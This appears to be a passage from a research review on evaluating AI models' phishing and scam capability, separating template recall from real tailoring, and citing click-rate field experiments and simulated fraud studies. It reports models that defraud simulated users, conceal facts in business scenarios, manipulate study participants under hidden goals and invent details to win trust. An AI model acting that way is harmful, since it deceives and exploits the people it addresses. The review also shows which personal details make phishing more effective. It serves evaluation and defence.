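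The government testers compared two judge models with human annotators on fraud and data-leak tasks in nine languages. One judge disagreed with the annotators in 15 to 36% of cases, depending on the language, and the other in 23 to 41%. Disagreement was generally highest for Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. On the fraud tasks alone, the two judges disagreed with the annotators in 10% and 14% of cases in French, and in 27% and 44% in Hindi. The less accurate judge officially supports only English.

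These figures are rough because each agent attempted 156 tasks per language, once each. The annotators were also judging whether the agent's behaviour was safe, which could be easier or harder than judging how natural a message sounds. Native speakers are also an imperfect standard. Vij and colleagues had few annotators for most languages, and some changed their minds when they saw the same prompt again.

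### The language itself changes how people respond

An evaluator could avoid judges by measuring how many people click, but the choice of language affects clicks too. In *Language as Lure*, Spero, Seow and colleagues (2025) sent test emails to 2,000 government employees in a Melanesian country. Each employee received one email a month for four months, in English or the local language, and all of them could read both. Two of the emails appeared to come from companies, and two from individuals who wanted help with a document.

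The personal requests drew more clicks in the local language than in English. *How email phishing scams can exploit Pacific culture* (University of Auckland, 2025) reports that more than 30% of employees clicked on the local-language version of the most successful request, which was about a church document. That was over twice the rate for the English version. The researchers had created both versions, so the difference had nothing to do with a model's skill. If a model had written the emails, an evaluator who looked only at clicks might have concluded that it was twice as good at phishing in the local language.

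Some employees said they clicked because they thought the sender was a friend or relative. In the University of Auckland's *Phishers target community-minded Pasifika with AI ‘help scams’* (2025), two of the researchers link this to a strong local obligation to help people who share one's language. They also suggest that people react more emotionally in their first language and more analytically in a second one. The study can't separate these explanations.

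The effect of writing to people in their first language may depend on the setting. Thomsen, Salemy and colleagues (2025), in *Linguistic Protection from Phishing*, found that fluent speakers of English as a second language in the United States were less likely to fall for phishing than native speakers, and were wary of emails in their first language. An email in the national language is normal in a government office, but someone living abroad may wonder why a stranger is using their mother tongue.

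Low click rates can also reflect the readers more than the message. In *Linguistic Hooks* (Menon, Vinayaga-Sureshkanth and colleagues, 2026), 19 African refugees who had recently settled in the United States did not interact with the test emails. Menon and colleagues attribute this to limited English and little experience with computers. Click rates are therefore comparable only between messages in the same language sent to similar people.

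### Separating translation from adaptation

To find out whether a model adapts a message or only translates one, an evaluator needs a translation to compare with the model's message. In the following design, the same model writes both.

1. Native speakers write a brief in their own language. It describes a local organisation, a recipient and a reason for writing, and includes at least one fact that makes the usual story wrong.
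2. The model writes a message from the brief.
3. The same model translates a familiar English template into that language, changing only the names. This is the translated-template control.
4. A native writer also produces a message from the brief.
5. Several native raters score all the messages without knowing where they came from. They give separate scores for how natural the language is and how well the message fits the situation.

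Using one model for both messages keeps its command of the language roughly constant, so a difference in fit is more likely to come from adaptation. The overdue-book notice shows how this works. Suppose the brief describes a library that charges no fines and asks late borrowers to telephone. A translated template would still ask for a fine. The scores, out of 5, might be:

| Notice | Natural language | Fit with the situation |
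|---|---|---|
| Template translated by the model | 4.3 | 2.0 |
| Model's notice from the brief | 4.4 | 3.8 |
| Native writer's notice from the brief | 4.8 | 4.5 |

The model's two notices are almost equally fluent, but the one written from the brief scores 1.8 points higher for fit to the situation. The native writer improved on the template by 2.5 points, so the model achieved about 70% of that improvement. If the notice from the brief had scored 4.4 for language but only 2.2 for fit, the evaluator would have good reason to think the model was filling in a translated template.

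Much of this follows the Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026), guidance from an industry body of AI developers. It recommends checking automated judges separately in each language, and having native speakers write tests from scratch and work with experts in the risk concerned. For phishing, at least some raters should therefore know how fraud works in their country. The guidance also recommends measuring uplift against what a web search in the same language provides. For phishing, the baseline could be a template translated with a free tool.

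The briefs and templates, like invented companies, should stay private. The English/Arabic corpus could supply pairs for the control, but a model that had memorised the Arabic half would not need to translate anything. Even with private briefs, a model could adapt a real scam it had memorised in the target language to fit the facts. To check for this, the evaluator could compare the model's messages with local phishing samples, and write several briefs for each language that call for different stories. If the model kept using the same story, that would suggest it was relying on a template, whichever language it had learned the template in.

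## Experiments on tailoring messages to a target

Translating a message can leave its story unchanged, but tailoring it to one person also tests the story, which has to fit facts about that person. Training data seldom includes details such as who shares an office with a particular payroll clerk or what the two are working on. If an evaluator supplies such details and the model uses them well, that part of the message can't be verbatim recall.

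A message that includes facts about the target may still be a template, with slots for an employer, a job title and a colleague's name. The evaluator therefore needs to know whether those facts changed the story or only filled the slots.

Well-known targets make for a weaker test of tailoring, because the model may have memorised facts about them. *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (Czybik, Kouam and colleagues, 2026) describes an early study in which Hazell used Wikipedia data to generate emails for more than 600 members of the UK Parliament. Those Wikipedia pages were probably in the model's training data. Czybik and colleagues chose ordinary university employees for their own experiment. Some of these people's web pages may also have been in training data, but a small model is unlikely to have memorised one administrator's page.

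### A field experiment with 7,700 employees

The experiment took place at TU Braunschweig, a German university, as part of its regular training against phishing. The researchers found public information about 4,010 of its 7,741 employees by searching the web for their email addresses. They then sent four kinds of email:

- 2,166 people received a generic email written by a person, a standard password-reset message adapted to the university's file-sharing service.
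- 2,165 people received a generic email written by GPT-4o, a survey invitation that the researchers chose from three candidates.
- 3,310 people received an email that models had tailored to them.
- 100 people received an email that a senior phishing researcher had tailored to them, after five minutes of reading about each person and two minutes of writing.

Employees without public information could receive only a generic email, and the researchers split them at random between the two generic emails. Of the employees with public information, they randomly assigned 100 to the human-tailored emails and 600 to the generic ones. The rest received the model-tailored emails.

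The researchers tailored the emails with small open models run on their own machines. Llama 3.2 (3 billion parameters) extracted facts from up to five web pages per person, and DeepSeek-R1 (14 billion) turned them into a profile. Phi-4 (14 billion) then picked one of 12 invented senders and wrote the email, usually about a conference, a collaboration or a seminar. For the writing step, the researchers used a version of Phi-4 that they had fine-tuned on phishing examples GPT-4o had generated for fictitious people. The emails' pretexts may therefore come from those examples, although the facts about the real targets could not.

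The university's administration and staff council had approved the training as mandatory, so the researchers did not ask for individual consent and nobody could opt out. Data protection officers at both institutions approved the study, but neither has an ethics review board. The researchers checked every email by hand and removed four. Anyone who clicked saw a page about recognising phishing, and the researchers recorded clicks anonymously so that the employer could not identify or punish anyone. All employees received a warning a week before the first emails, which probably lowered the click rates. The university also set its spam filter to let the emails through, so the click rates measure how readers responded, not whether the emails could get past a filter. The researchers have not released their code.

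The generic emails drew clicks from 3.9% of recipients overall, the model-tailored emails from 10.0%, and the human-tailored ones from 24.2%. The published 10.0% is a share of emails sent, while the other two are shares of emails delivered. The table gives all rates as shares of emails delivered.

| Email | Recipients | Delivered | Clicks | Click rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generic, by a person | No public information | 1,635 | 65 | 4.0% |
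| Generic, by GPT-4o | No public information | 1,471 | 47 | 3.2% |
| Generic, by a person | Public information | 283 | 14 | 4.9% |
| Generic, by GPT-4o | Public information | 264 | 18 | 6.8% |
| Tailored by models | Public information | 3,177 | 330 | 10.4% |
| Tailored by a person | Public information | 99 | 24 | 24.2% |

### What each comparison isolates

A person wrote one of the two generic emails and GPT-4o wrote the other. Their overall click rates were nearly equal, at 4.1% for the person's email and 3.7% for GPT-4o's. This result gives little information about people and models in general, because there was only one email of each kind, the two used different pretexts, and the password-reset email resembled messages in the university's earlier training.

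Czybik and colleagues conclude that tailoring by models almost triples the click rate. However, their figure for generic emails comes mostly from employees without public information, who seem to click less whatever they receive. The two generic emails together drew clicks from 3.6% of these employees, compared with 5.9% (32 of 547) of employees with public information. The fairer comparison is therefore between 10.4% for tailored emails and 5.9% for generic ones, which is less than double. The difference of 4.5 percentage points is still unlikely to be due to chance (95% confidence interval roughly 2 to 7 points).

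Even this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the personal facts, because the tailored emails also had different senders and subjects. An invitation to a conference may appeal more to academics than a password reset does. A generic conference invitation from the same invented senders would have shown how much of the gain came from the subject.

The human-tailored and model-tailored emails are better matched. The person worked from the same kind of public information and used the same senders, and the recipients were a random sample of the same population, so this comparison comes closest to isolating how well the writer used the facts. The person's click rate was more than twice the models', although with 99 emails the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 17 to 34%. The public information could evidently support better emails than the models wrote. A model that relied on stock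 frames would fall short in this way, but so would one that simply wrote badly, and models of this size were far from the best even at the time of the study.

The models did worst with the people they had most information about. The researchers divided recipients into three groups by the length of their profiles:

| Profile | Tailored by models | Both generic emails |
|---|---|---|
| Short (up to 476 tokens) | 12.7% | 5.5% |
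| Medium (477 to 656 tokens) | 12.1% | 6.6% |
| Long (over 656 tokens) | 6.3% | 5.5% |

Tailoring gave almost no advantage for people with long profiles. Czybik and colleagues suggest that the model paraphrased long profiles more and lost the concrete details, but their evidence is slight. The median email repeated 17% of the tokens in a long profile and 18% of those in a short or medium one, and 17% of a long profile is usually more text. Another possible explanation is that people with long profiles are senior academics who have learned to ignore the many dubious conference invitations they receive. Their response to the generic emails was about average, so they were probably not more careful about email in general.

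The models tailored each email in about 45 seconds for about 3 cents, while the person took seven minutes. Even a model that only filled slots in a template would let an attacker target more people.

### A good shared email did as well as tailored ones

*Evaluating large language models' ability to automate spear phishing* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2026) reports much higher click rates from a much smaller experiment. The researchers recruited 101 people, mostly at universities, and randomly assigned each to one of four groups. Participants knew they would receive "targeted marketing emails" but not that these would be phishing.

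| Email | Approximate clicks | Click rate |
|---|---|---|
| Existing scam email, adapted | 3 of 26 | 12% |
| Written by human experts | 13 of 24 | 54% |
| Written by AI | 14 of 26 | 54% |
| Written by AI, with human corrections | 14 of 25 | 56% |

For the AI emails, GPT-4o searched the web for information about each person and Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the message. The search produced an accurate and useful profile in 88% of cases and found the wrong person in 4%. Participants had given their affiliation and field when they signed up, which made the search somewhat easier.

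The gap between 12% and 54% is far too large to be chance, but the comparison does not isolate the effect of personalisation. The control was a spam email about a research workshop that charged a fee, and the researchers had edited the email until email programs stopped blocking it. The AI emails included personal facts, but they were also better written and made a more attractive offer, and any of these differences could have raised the click rate.

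The expert email better shows what the personal facts added, because it contained hardly any. Everyone in that group received the same invitation to join a research project, with only the name changed. The project covered several disciplines, so it suited almost any student or researcher. This email drew as many clicks as messages that mentioned each recipient's own work. About 40% of the people in the AI groups who explained their reaction said personalisation had made them trust the email, compared with about 20% in the expert group. The click rates give no sign that this extra trust led to more clicks.

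Two problems make the tie between experts and AI uncertain. With about 25 people per group, the true rates could differ by more than 25 percentage points in either direction. The expert emails also contained a mistake. In 11 of the 24, the link covered a large block of text instead of a few words, and 8 of those 11 recipients (73%) clicked. Of the 13 who received the email as intended, 5 (38%) clicked. Heiding and colleagues point out that the mistake's apparent effect could be noise.

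The same experiment first appeared in a preprint, *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024), which presents the result as a large improvement on the year before. In the earlier experiment, reported in *Devising and Detecting Phishing* (2023), Heiding, Schneier and colleagues sent 112 people emails about a gift card for the same coffee chain. GPT-4's email drew clicks from 30 to 44% of recipients, emails that people wrote using expert rules drew 69 to 79%, and the control, an existing phishing email, drew 19 to 28%.

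GPT-4's emails did clearly worse than the experts' in 2023, and Claude's tied with the experts' a year later. Claude was a newer model, but its emails were also more personal, because it had a profile of each recipient while GPT-4 had written to a shared theme. The experts' rate was also lower in the second experiment, which used a different email and different participants. These changes could account for part of the apparent progress.

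### One or two real details in each email

An evaluator can also count how many of the supplied facts appear in the message. *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* reports such a count for emails based on public Instagram posts by 200 people. Five older models wrote 17,916 emails, which the researchers did not send. Two of the models were open (Llama 3.3 and Gemma 7B) and three were commercial (Claude 3 Haiku, GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Flash).

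A person's posts contained eight or nine different names of people, places, organisations and the like. The models' emails contained 17 to 50, most of them made up. Only one or two details about the person, such as a musical hobby or a recent trip, carried over from the posts to the emails. The higher counts may combine several emails for the same person, because 50 names would hardly fit in one short message.

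This looks like a template with one or two slots, partly because the researchers' prompts told the models to build each email around a single aspect of the person's life, such as location or interests. The invented names are also ambiguous, because a model reciting a known scam would bring in names from its training data, while a model composing a story would need to invent some. To tell these apart, an evaluator could search a collection of known phishing messages for the names and the sentences around them.

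Three language models judged each email on a series of yes-or-no questions, and no model judged its own emails. The researchers put 3,937 real phishing emails from the Anti-Phishing Working Group through the same process. For five of the questions, the table shows the share of emails that passed.

| Question | Five models, lowest to highest | Real phishing |
|---|---|---|
| Is it personalised? | 75–92% | 9% |
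| Is the sender credible? | 57–88% | 15% |
| Is it persuasive? | 78–100% | 33% |
| Does the language read naturally? | 100% | 51% |
| Is the request clear? | 79–94% | 64% |

The researchers argue that the models' advantage comes mainly from the social-media details, because the gaps are largest for personalisation and credible senders. But the 49-point gap for natural language is larger than the gap in sender credibility for Llama and Gemma. As in the experiment by Heiding and colleagues, the models' messages were both better written and better tailored.

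The real emails are also a weak baseline for tailoring. The researchers selected them as spear phishing, which they defined as targeted and personalised, but only 9% passed the question about personalisation, so most were apparently ordinary phishing.

The models did much better when tested on whether an email fitted the person's posts, with between 87 and 98% of their emails passing. However, an email based on someone's location passed if the place it named appeared in their posts, so a mail merge that filled in the right place name could pass.

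The emails for each person varied in wording, with low Jaccard similarity between them (0.20 to 0.23) and 61 to 89% of their word pairs distinct. But the prompts asked for seven kinds of attack and five kinds of personal detail, which accounts for some of this variety. Template reuse would be easier to see in emails that the same prompt produced for different people. If only details such as the hobby and city changed, the model was filling in a template.

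### Adding facts one level at a time

Francia, Hansen and colleagues (2026), in *Engineered Persuasion*, varied the amount of personal information used to write phishing emails and had the targets judge them. They recruited 180 working adults in the United States, who supplied facts about their own jobs. GPT-4o then wrote eight emails for each person, two at each of four levels, with each level adding facts to the one before. The participants knew that the emails were simulated phishing. They rated how convincing each one was from 0 to 100 and chose whether they would open the link, investigate, delete the email or report it. Four emails failed to generate, which left 1,436 ratings.

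| Level | Facts available to the model | Average rating | Would open the link |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Workplace | 56.6 | 31.9% |
| 2 | Also name and job title | 59.5 | 36.4% |
| 3 | Also job responsibilities | 60.7 | 36.3% |
| 4 | Also a coworker and a shared project | 64.3 | 43.0% |

The odds of choosing the link rose by 28% per level (95% confidence interval 13 to 46%). Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so the chance itself rose by less than 28%. For someone with a 32% chance of choosing the link, the odds are 0.32 ÷ 0.68, or 0.47. Raising them by 28% gives 0.60, which is a chance of about 38%.

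The results behind the 28% average were also uneven, and only level 4 differed clearly from level 1 in how many people would open the link. The name and job title, which are the easiest facts to put in a template, made little difference. The coworker and shared project made more difference, and they are also the facts least likely to be in any training data. This is consistent with the model building a story around them, but a template with a slot for a colleague's name could have the same effect.

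The prompt told GPT-4o to include every fact it received, so including them doesn't demonstrate skill. The participants' comments are more useful because they show whether the facts fitted. Of 329 comments about personal relevance, 220 described it as a reason to believe the email and 109 as a reason to doubt it. One person was asked to bring lesson plans but never uses them, and another read about an events team that their workplace doesn't have. Here the model seems to have added details typical of a job or workplace, as a template would. Participants also objected that a real request would have come by phone or through a chat program, and 58 of the 62 comments about the channel were negative.

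The levels differ in more than the number of facts, because GPT-4o chose a new story and sender for each email. Participants said they would open the link in 47.3% of the 300 emails in which a named sender mentioned the participant's coworker, compared with 31.0% of emails from a department. But all 300 were at level 4, so Francia and colleagues could not separate the effect of mentioning a coworker from the effect of having more facts.

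### Clicks, ratings and stated intentions

These experiments measured three different outcomes, and each tests the use of personal facts in a different way.

| Outcome | What readers knew | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Clicks (Czybik and colleagues, Heiding and colleagues) | Whether the facts were right, but not that this email was a test | A click does not show which part of the email worked |
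| Ratings by strangers (*Context-Aware Spear Phishing*) | Nothing about the target | A false detail can look as good as a true one |
| Ratings and intentions of the targets (Francia and colleagues) | Whether the facts were right, and that the email was simulated | People may act differently in their own inbox |

Clicks are the measure closest to what an attacker wants, but they are hard to interpret. Czybik and colleagues asked everyone who clicked to fill in a questionnaire, and only 19 of 498 people completed it. Clicks also depend heavily on the setting. The employees had received a warning about phishing, while Heiding and colleagues' volunteers had signed up for targeted marketing. This difference alone could account for much of the gap between 10% and 54%, so we shouldn't attribute all of it to the stronger models.

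Only some clicks lead to a payment, and Heiding and colleagues found no credible figure for that share in phishing. To estimate profits, they borrowed rates of 0.6 to 7.9% from legitimate online marketing. Over this range, their estimate for fully automated phishing runs from a loss of $11 an hour to a profit of $310 an hour, valuing the attacker's time at US wages. An evaluator who wants to express uplift in money would face the same uncertainty.

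Strangers' ratings are the weakest test of tailoring. *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* had 70 people each rate three phishing emails and two ordinary ones. On a suspiciousness scale from 1 to 5, the models' emails averaged 2.75 and real phishing emails averaged 4.44. The group that saw the models' emails rated the ordinary ones slightly more suspicious, at 3.11. But the raters were not the people the emails addressed and could not check the details, so an invented holiday would make an email look as personal to them as a real holiday would.

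The targets' own ratings avoid this problem and can also reveal effects that clicks miss. Among participants who said they would not open the link, the share who would report the email fell from 37% at level 1 to 28% at level 4. If people behaved the same way at work, their employers would hear about fewer of the tailored attacks. The survey contained no real links and no legitimate emails, so the overall share who said they would open a link, 36.9%, does not predict how many would click. The differences between levels are more reliable because the same people rated all four.

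### The missing control

None of these experiments included a control in which the emails contained another person's details. An evaluator could create one by taking the emails a model wrote for each target, replacing the facts with someone else's, and sending them to the original targets. The writing quality, length and apparent personalisation would stay the same. If as many people clicked as with the correct details, the emails worked because they looked personal, and the correct facts contributed little.

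This control shows whether correct facts matter, but not whether the model composed a story around them, because wrong names would also spoil a plain template. To test this, the evaluator can also put the target's facts into an email that the model wrote for someone else.

Two library members show the difference. Ana has borrowed a gardening book and lives in a village that the library's van visits on Tuesdays. Ben has borrowed a crime novel and works nights in town, near a return box that never closes. A model writes a reminder for each of them, with a link for renewing the book. The library then tests four versions, each on a separate group of 1,000 members like Ana, with these invented results:

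| Version | What Ana reads | Click rate |
|---|---|---|
| Her story, her details | Give the gardening book to the van driver in your village | 12% |
| Her story, Ben's details | Give the crime novel to the van driver in town | 4% |
| Ben's story, her details | Put the gardening book in the all-night box in your village | 9% |
| No details | Please return your book | 6% |

The correct details raise the click rate by 8 points compared with Ben's details, but by only 6 compared with the version with no details. The 2-point difference arises because wrong details lower the click rate, so an evaluator who compared against only the swapped version would overstate the benefit of tailoring.

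The 3-point difference between the first and third versions is the best evidence of composition. Ana's village has no all-night box, so Ben's story doesn't suit her even with her details filled in. A model that only filled slots would have written nearly the same reminder for both members, so swapping the stories would have changed almost nothing. The difference has a 95% confidence interval of about 0.3 to 5.7 points, so even 1,000 people per version is barely enough to detect it, and 25 per group would be far too few.

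Studies of personalisation outside phishing already use similar controls. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026), which examines how models flatter their users, gives a model the same test questions with a matching identity, a mismatched identity and no identity. In *Personalized AI Scaffolds Synergistic Multi-Turn Collaboration in Creative Work* (2025), some participants worked with an AI that had received a randomly assigned profile. The researchers also measured how far that profile differed from the participant's real one, which matters because a random profile can partly match the person by chance.

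The choice of the other person affects what the swap measures. *PRIME* (2025), a system for personalising language models, replaced users' profiles with those of more or less similar users, and performance fell on every measure. For phishing, swapping details between two accountants in the same office would test whether the model used facts about the individual, while swapping an accountant's details with a nurse's would mostly test whether it got the profession right. *Less Is Personal* (2026) matches the replacement records on content, but notes that the comparison still does not isolate a causal effect of the user's identity. The swapped facts may differ in other ways, such as how interesting each person's project is.

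The evaluator should also check the details the model added. *The Personalization Mirage* (2026) describes a method in which a judge lists every claim a response makes about the user and compares each one with the facts the model received. Without this step, a made-up detail that is wrong would weaken the correct version too, and the swap would appear to matter less than it does.

Sending one employee's details to another would breach the first employee's privacy. The evaluator could instead take the swapped details from an invented person, or use a survey like that of Francia and colleagues, where participants supply facts about themselves and agree to read simulated emails. In either case, the targets themselves have to read the emails, because strangers could not tell which details were the target's.

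## Scam conversations that unfold over many turns

A tailored email uses facts that the model has before it starts writing. In a conversation, the other person keeps supplying new facts, and each reply has to fit what they just said. Suppose a library's chat assistant asks a member to return an overdue book, and the member answers that a neighbour borrowed it and has since moved to Norway. A model reciting a reminder would go on to mention the fine, while one composing its reply might ask whether the neighbour could post the book back.

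Verbatim recall also becomes less likely with every turn. If the library member could give five quite different answers each time, there would be 5^10, or nearly 10 million, possible ten-turn conversations, and the training data is unlikely to contain more than a few of them. This count exaggerates the difficulty, because one polite reminder that the book is still due might suit all five answers, and a single script would then cover every path. A conversation therefore tests composition only at the turns where a stock reply would not work.

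### Scams that follow a script

Many scams have a stock plot, so a model could write new sentences while moving through a memorised sequence of events. Romance-baiting is an example. The scammer befriends or courts someone online for weeks, then steers them towards a fake investment. Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025), in *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, interviewed five victims and 145 insiders, many of them trafficking survivors whom crime syndicates had forced to work in compounds in Southeast Asia. They divide the scam into three stages:

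- **Hook:** operators message large numbers of strangers and drop those who seem poor or suspicious.
- **Line:** over weeks or months, they build trust through friendly daily messages under an invented identity.
- **Sinker:** senior staff persuade the victim to pay into a fraudulent investment platform.

In one operation of about 300 people, 87% of the staff worked on Hook and Line. They had detailed playbooks, and one survivor described copying and pasting ready-made dialogue. If such material is on the web, or if enough victims have described it there, a model could bring up money at the right time by loosely reusing a template, without planning anything.

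However, the scripts don't seem to cover everything. Insiders said that Sinker takes improvisation and a careful reading of the victim's emotions, so only specialists handle it. All 34 insiders the researchers interviewed about AI from late 2024 onwards reported daily use of ChatGPT. Among other things, operators paste in the victim's messages and ask for a reply, which suggests that the playbook doesn't always have one.

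Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Anatomy of Conversational Scams*, looked for stock patterns in scams that models acted out. They paired eight models as scammer and victim and collected 18,648 dialogues of up to ten turns, in English and Chinese. An algorithm grouped the scammers' messages by topic, and the researchers sorted these groups into ten strategies, such as claiming authority, creating urgency or moving to another channel. The same ten strategies recurred across models and in both languages.

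The researchers had built in some of the regularity that makes this look like template reuse. Each of the ten fraud types had its own prompt, which set out the typical course of the conversation and drew on case descriptions from China's Ministry of Public Security. The people sorting the topics also checked that every strategy matched one already known from research on scams, so they were unlikely to find a new one. The strategies are also broad enough to appear in harmless messages, such as a library reminder that creates urgency by giving a deadline.

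The mix of strategies varied by language. Creating urgency had a coverage of 78% in English and 51% in Chinese, so the models were not following one fixed script in both. They may have been adapting to the language, or they may have learned different scams in each.

### A week of messages from a model and a person

Gressel and colleagues also tested the Line stage on volunteers. For seven days, each participant messaged two partners on WhatsApp for at least 15 minutes a day each, believing both were people. One partner was a person from the lead researcher's university with six hours of training. The other was an agent, built mainly on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, that received summaries of earlier days and the 20 latest messages. On the last day, each partner tried to persuade the participant to install a harmless app. An ethics board had approved the deception, and the researchers told participants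 the truth afterwards. Of the 32 people who enrolled, 22 finished.

Participants trusted the model more. The difference was significant for emotional trust (p = 0.004), sense of connection (p = 0.020) and overall trust (p = 0.007). It was in the same direction but weaker for reliability (p = 0.076) and for a scale designed for online contact (p = 0.085).

The model persuaded 46% of the 22 participants to install its app (about 10 people), and the person persuaded 18% (about 4). Everyone received both requests, so the strength of this evidence depends on how many people installed both apps. An exact test for paired data gives p = 0.03 if all four who complied with the person also complied with the model, and p = 0.18 if nobody complied with both. Some participants may also have preferred one app to the other, since the person recommended a puzzle app and the model a productivity app.

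The human partners were novices who lacked the months of practice that real operators have. The model was also very attentive, and participants sent it 70 to 80% of all their messages. Some of the extra trust may have come from the model's constant attention rather than from skill in deception.

The trial is only a partial test of whether the model relied on recall. A model can't have memorised its replies to what a stranger tells it about their own week, and participants described the model as a good listener. But the researchers gave both partners a seven-day agenda based on scam playbooks and victims' chats, and the agent received that day's part each morning. The trial therefore can't show whether the model would have planned such a week itself, or whether its plan would have come from memory.

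Participants also accepted simple excuses when the model forgot someone's name or introduced itself a second time. A high compliance rate therefore doesn't show that every reply fitted the conversation.

### Why counting tactics can mislead

An evaluator could avoid the cost of such trials by counting the manipulative tactics in a conversation. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this count predicts success. The Google DeepMind researchers ran nine experiments with 10,101 people in the United States, the United Kingdom and India, on questions of public policy, finance and health.

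Participants rated their view of a topic from 0 to 100. Some then discussed it with Gemini 3 Pro for at least five exchanges, while a control group read information cards. Afterwards everyone rated their view again and could act on it, including by committing money. The model had a hidden goal of arguing for one side. In one version its instructions required particular manipulative tactics, and in the other they gave only the goal and prohibited deception. The cards also favoured one side, so one-sided information alone would not explain a larger change among people who talked to the model.

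The model could change people's beliefs and behaviour, by amounts that varied with the topic and the country. But how often it used manipulative tactics did not consistently predict how far people changed, so Akbulut and colleagues recommend measuring the tactics and their effects separately.

This is a problem for any scam test that scores messages by the tactics they contain. Known scams are full of urgency and appeals to authority, so a model that copied one would get a high score even if it persuaded nobody. The score would reward resemblance, as the realism ratings for phishing emails did. The finding may not apply exactly to fraud, because these conversations were not scams and the researchers counted every change of mind, including those caused by good arguments.

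### Fraud success and general capability

If better models are also better at fraud, their success might seem to come from skill rather than memory. Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *When AI Agents Collude Online*, provide the main evidence. They built a simulated social network in which language models played 100 ordinary users and 10 fraudsters. The fraudsters started with posts based on 28 common types of fraud. They could then comment in public, plan together in secret, and send users private messages asking for money. The researchers measured success in two ways:

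conversation rate = private conversations that led to a successful fraud ÷ all private conversations between fraudsters and users

population rate = users defrauded ÷ all users

The same model, Qwen 2.5 with 32 billion parameters, played the users throughout this comparison. Some of the results were:

| Model playing the fraudsters | Conversation rate | Population rate |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5, 72 billion parameters | 0% | 2% |
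| GPT-4o | 11.1% | 4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 21.1% | 5% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 45.8% | 11% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 60.2% | 41% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 64.0% | 17% |

Models with higher general capability usually defrauded more users, though Gemini 2.5 Flash defrauded fewer than its capability would suggest. Refusals explain little of this pattern. Llama 3.1 405B often chose to do nothing, but the other models rarely refused, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused only 0.3% of the time. One percentage point in the population rate is one user, so small differences mean little. The paper gives DeepSeek-V3's rate as 11, 12 and 15% in different places, apparently for the same conditions.

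Longer conversations also helped the fraudsters. With a limit of 5 rounds, DeepSeek-R1 succeeded in 10.8% of conversations and Claude Sonnet 4 in 10.2%. With a limit of 40, the rates were 60.2% and 76.5%. Some increase is inevitable because more rounds give more chances to succeed. However, a test of 5 or 10 rounds would have rated the two models as equal.

The correlation with capability suggests that knowing a scam's plot is not enough to succeed at it. All the fraudsters had the same goal and the same kind of opening posts. The weaker models also started private conversations, but they almost never got any money. Common scams are probably in their training data too, so they should have done better if a stock script were enough.

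But the correlation doesn't show that the stronger models composed their scams. Larger models tend to be more capable, and Merrill and colleagues found that larger models copy more of their training data, so a stronger model may have memorised more scams in more detail. General capability also includes following instructions and keeping track of a long conversation, which help a model carry out a memorised plot as much as an original one.

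An evaluator could separate these explanations by running each model on both a well-known scam and an unfamiliar one. In an invented example, a weaker model succeeds in 20% of conversations with the well-known scam and 5% with the unfamiliar one. There are two possible results for a stronger model:

| | Well-known scam | Unfamiliar scam | Share of success kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker model | 20% | 5% | 25% |
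| Stronger model, result A | 60% | 15% | 25% |
| Stronger model, result B | 60% | 45% | 75% |

Under result A, the stronger model is three times as successful as the weaker one but depends just as much on the familiar plot, whereas under result B it depends on that plot far less. A study that used only well-known scams would find the same correlation between success and capability in both cases. As with altered scenarios, the evaluator would need human results for both the familiar and the unfamiliar scam, in case the unfamiliar one is harder.

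### Tests that mainly measure willingness

In Squire's marketplace test, the same model plays both the seller and the buyer, and the seller offers free furniture but asks for a delivery fee in advance. The buyer paid in 737 of 1,200 conversations (61%), and in 73% of those where the seller went along with the task.

These payments are weak evidence for or against recall, because the task required little planning. The instructions gave the seller the price, a fallback offer and the ways to pay, and half of the successful conversations ended by about the third turn. Consumer-protection agencies also describe this scam publicly, so a model could easily have learned it.

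The most cautious of the four buyer types was a better test, because this buyer would pay only with some evidence of who the seller was, and the seller's instructions contained no name or phone number. When the seller went along with the task, only 21% of these buyers paid. The model Kimi K3 invented a phone number in 16 of these conversations, and the buyer paid every time. Kimi K3 was meeting a demand its instructions did not cover, though making up a number is an obvious response. All 33 phone numbers that sellers invented in the study began with 555, the range American films use for fictional numbers, so even the improvised details followed a convention.

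Because Squire published the prompts, she suggests keeping some versions private in future runs, in case later models recognise the test.

*FraudBench* (Kolt, 2026) measured models' willingness to commit fraud without asking them to. Each of its 159 scenarios, based on US court cases, gives the model an opportunity to misstate or hide an important fact in a business setting. Across 20 models, the fraud rate was 3.0% when the model advised a user, 14.7% when it drafted a message for the user to send, and 21.4% when it acted on the user's behalf. The models hid facts more often than they misstated them. Leaving out a fact takes hardly any skill, and the scenarios are single exchanges, so the fraud rate doesn't show whether a model could sustain a scam over many turns.

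Mai and colleagues measured a mixture of skill and willingness, since the model refused or gave only generic information in 88.5% of cases. Their multi-turn test doesn't include a victim. The model receives 12 requests from a would-be criminal, two for each of six stages from planning to scaling up. The requests stay the same whatever the model answers, so it never has to react to someone who hesitates or objects.

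Larger and newer models did not clearly score higher in this test, whereas more capable models succeeded more often in the simulated social network. Safeguards probably explain much of the difference, because they lowered scores in this test, while models rarely refused in the simulation. The correlation between capability and success can disappear when the strongest models are also the most likely to refuse.

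Mai and colleagues chose complex scams, and they caution that more common frauds, such as forging documents, might give different results because more about them appeared in the models' training data. Running the same test on common and rare frauds would show whether this is true.

The table shows what each study mainly measures and who was on the other side of the conversation.

| Study | Who responds to the model | What it mainly measures |
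|---|---|---|
| Gressel and colleagues | Volunteers who think it is a person | Skill, with the plot supplied |
| Akbulut and colleagues | People recruited online | Use of tactics and success, separately |
| Ren and colleagues | Simulated users | Skill |
| Yuan and colleagues | One of eight models | Patterns of strategy |
| Squire | The same model as the seller | Willingness |
| Kolt | Nobody, after a single response | Willingness |
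| Mai and colleagues | A fixed list of requests | Skill and willingness together |

### Whether simulated victims can stand in for people

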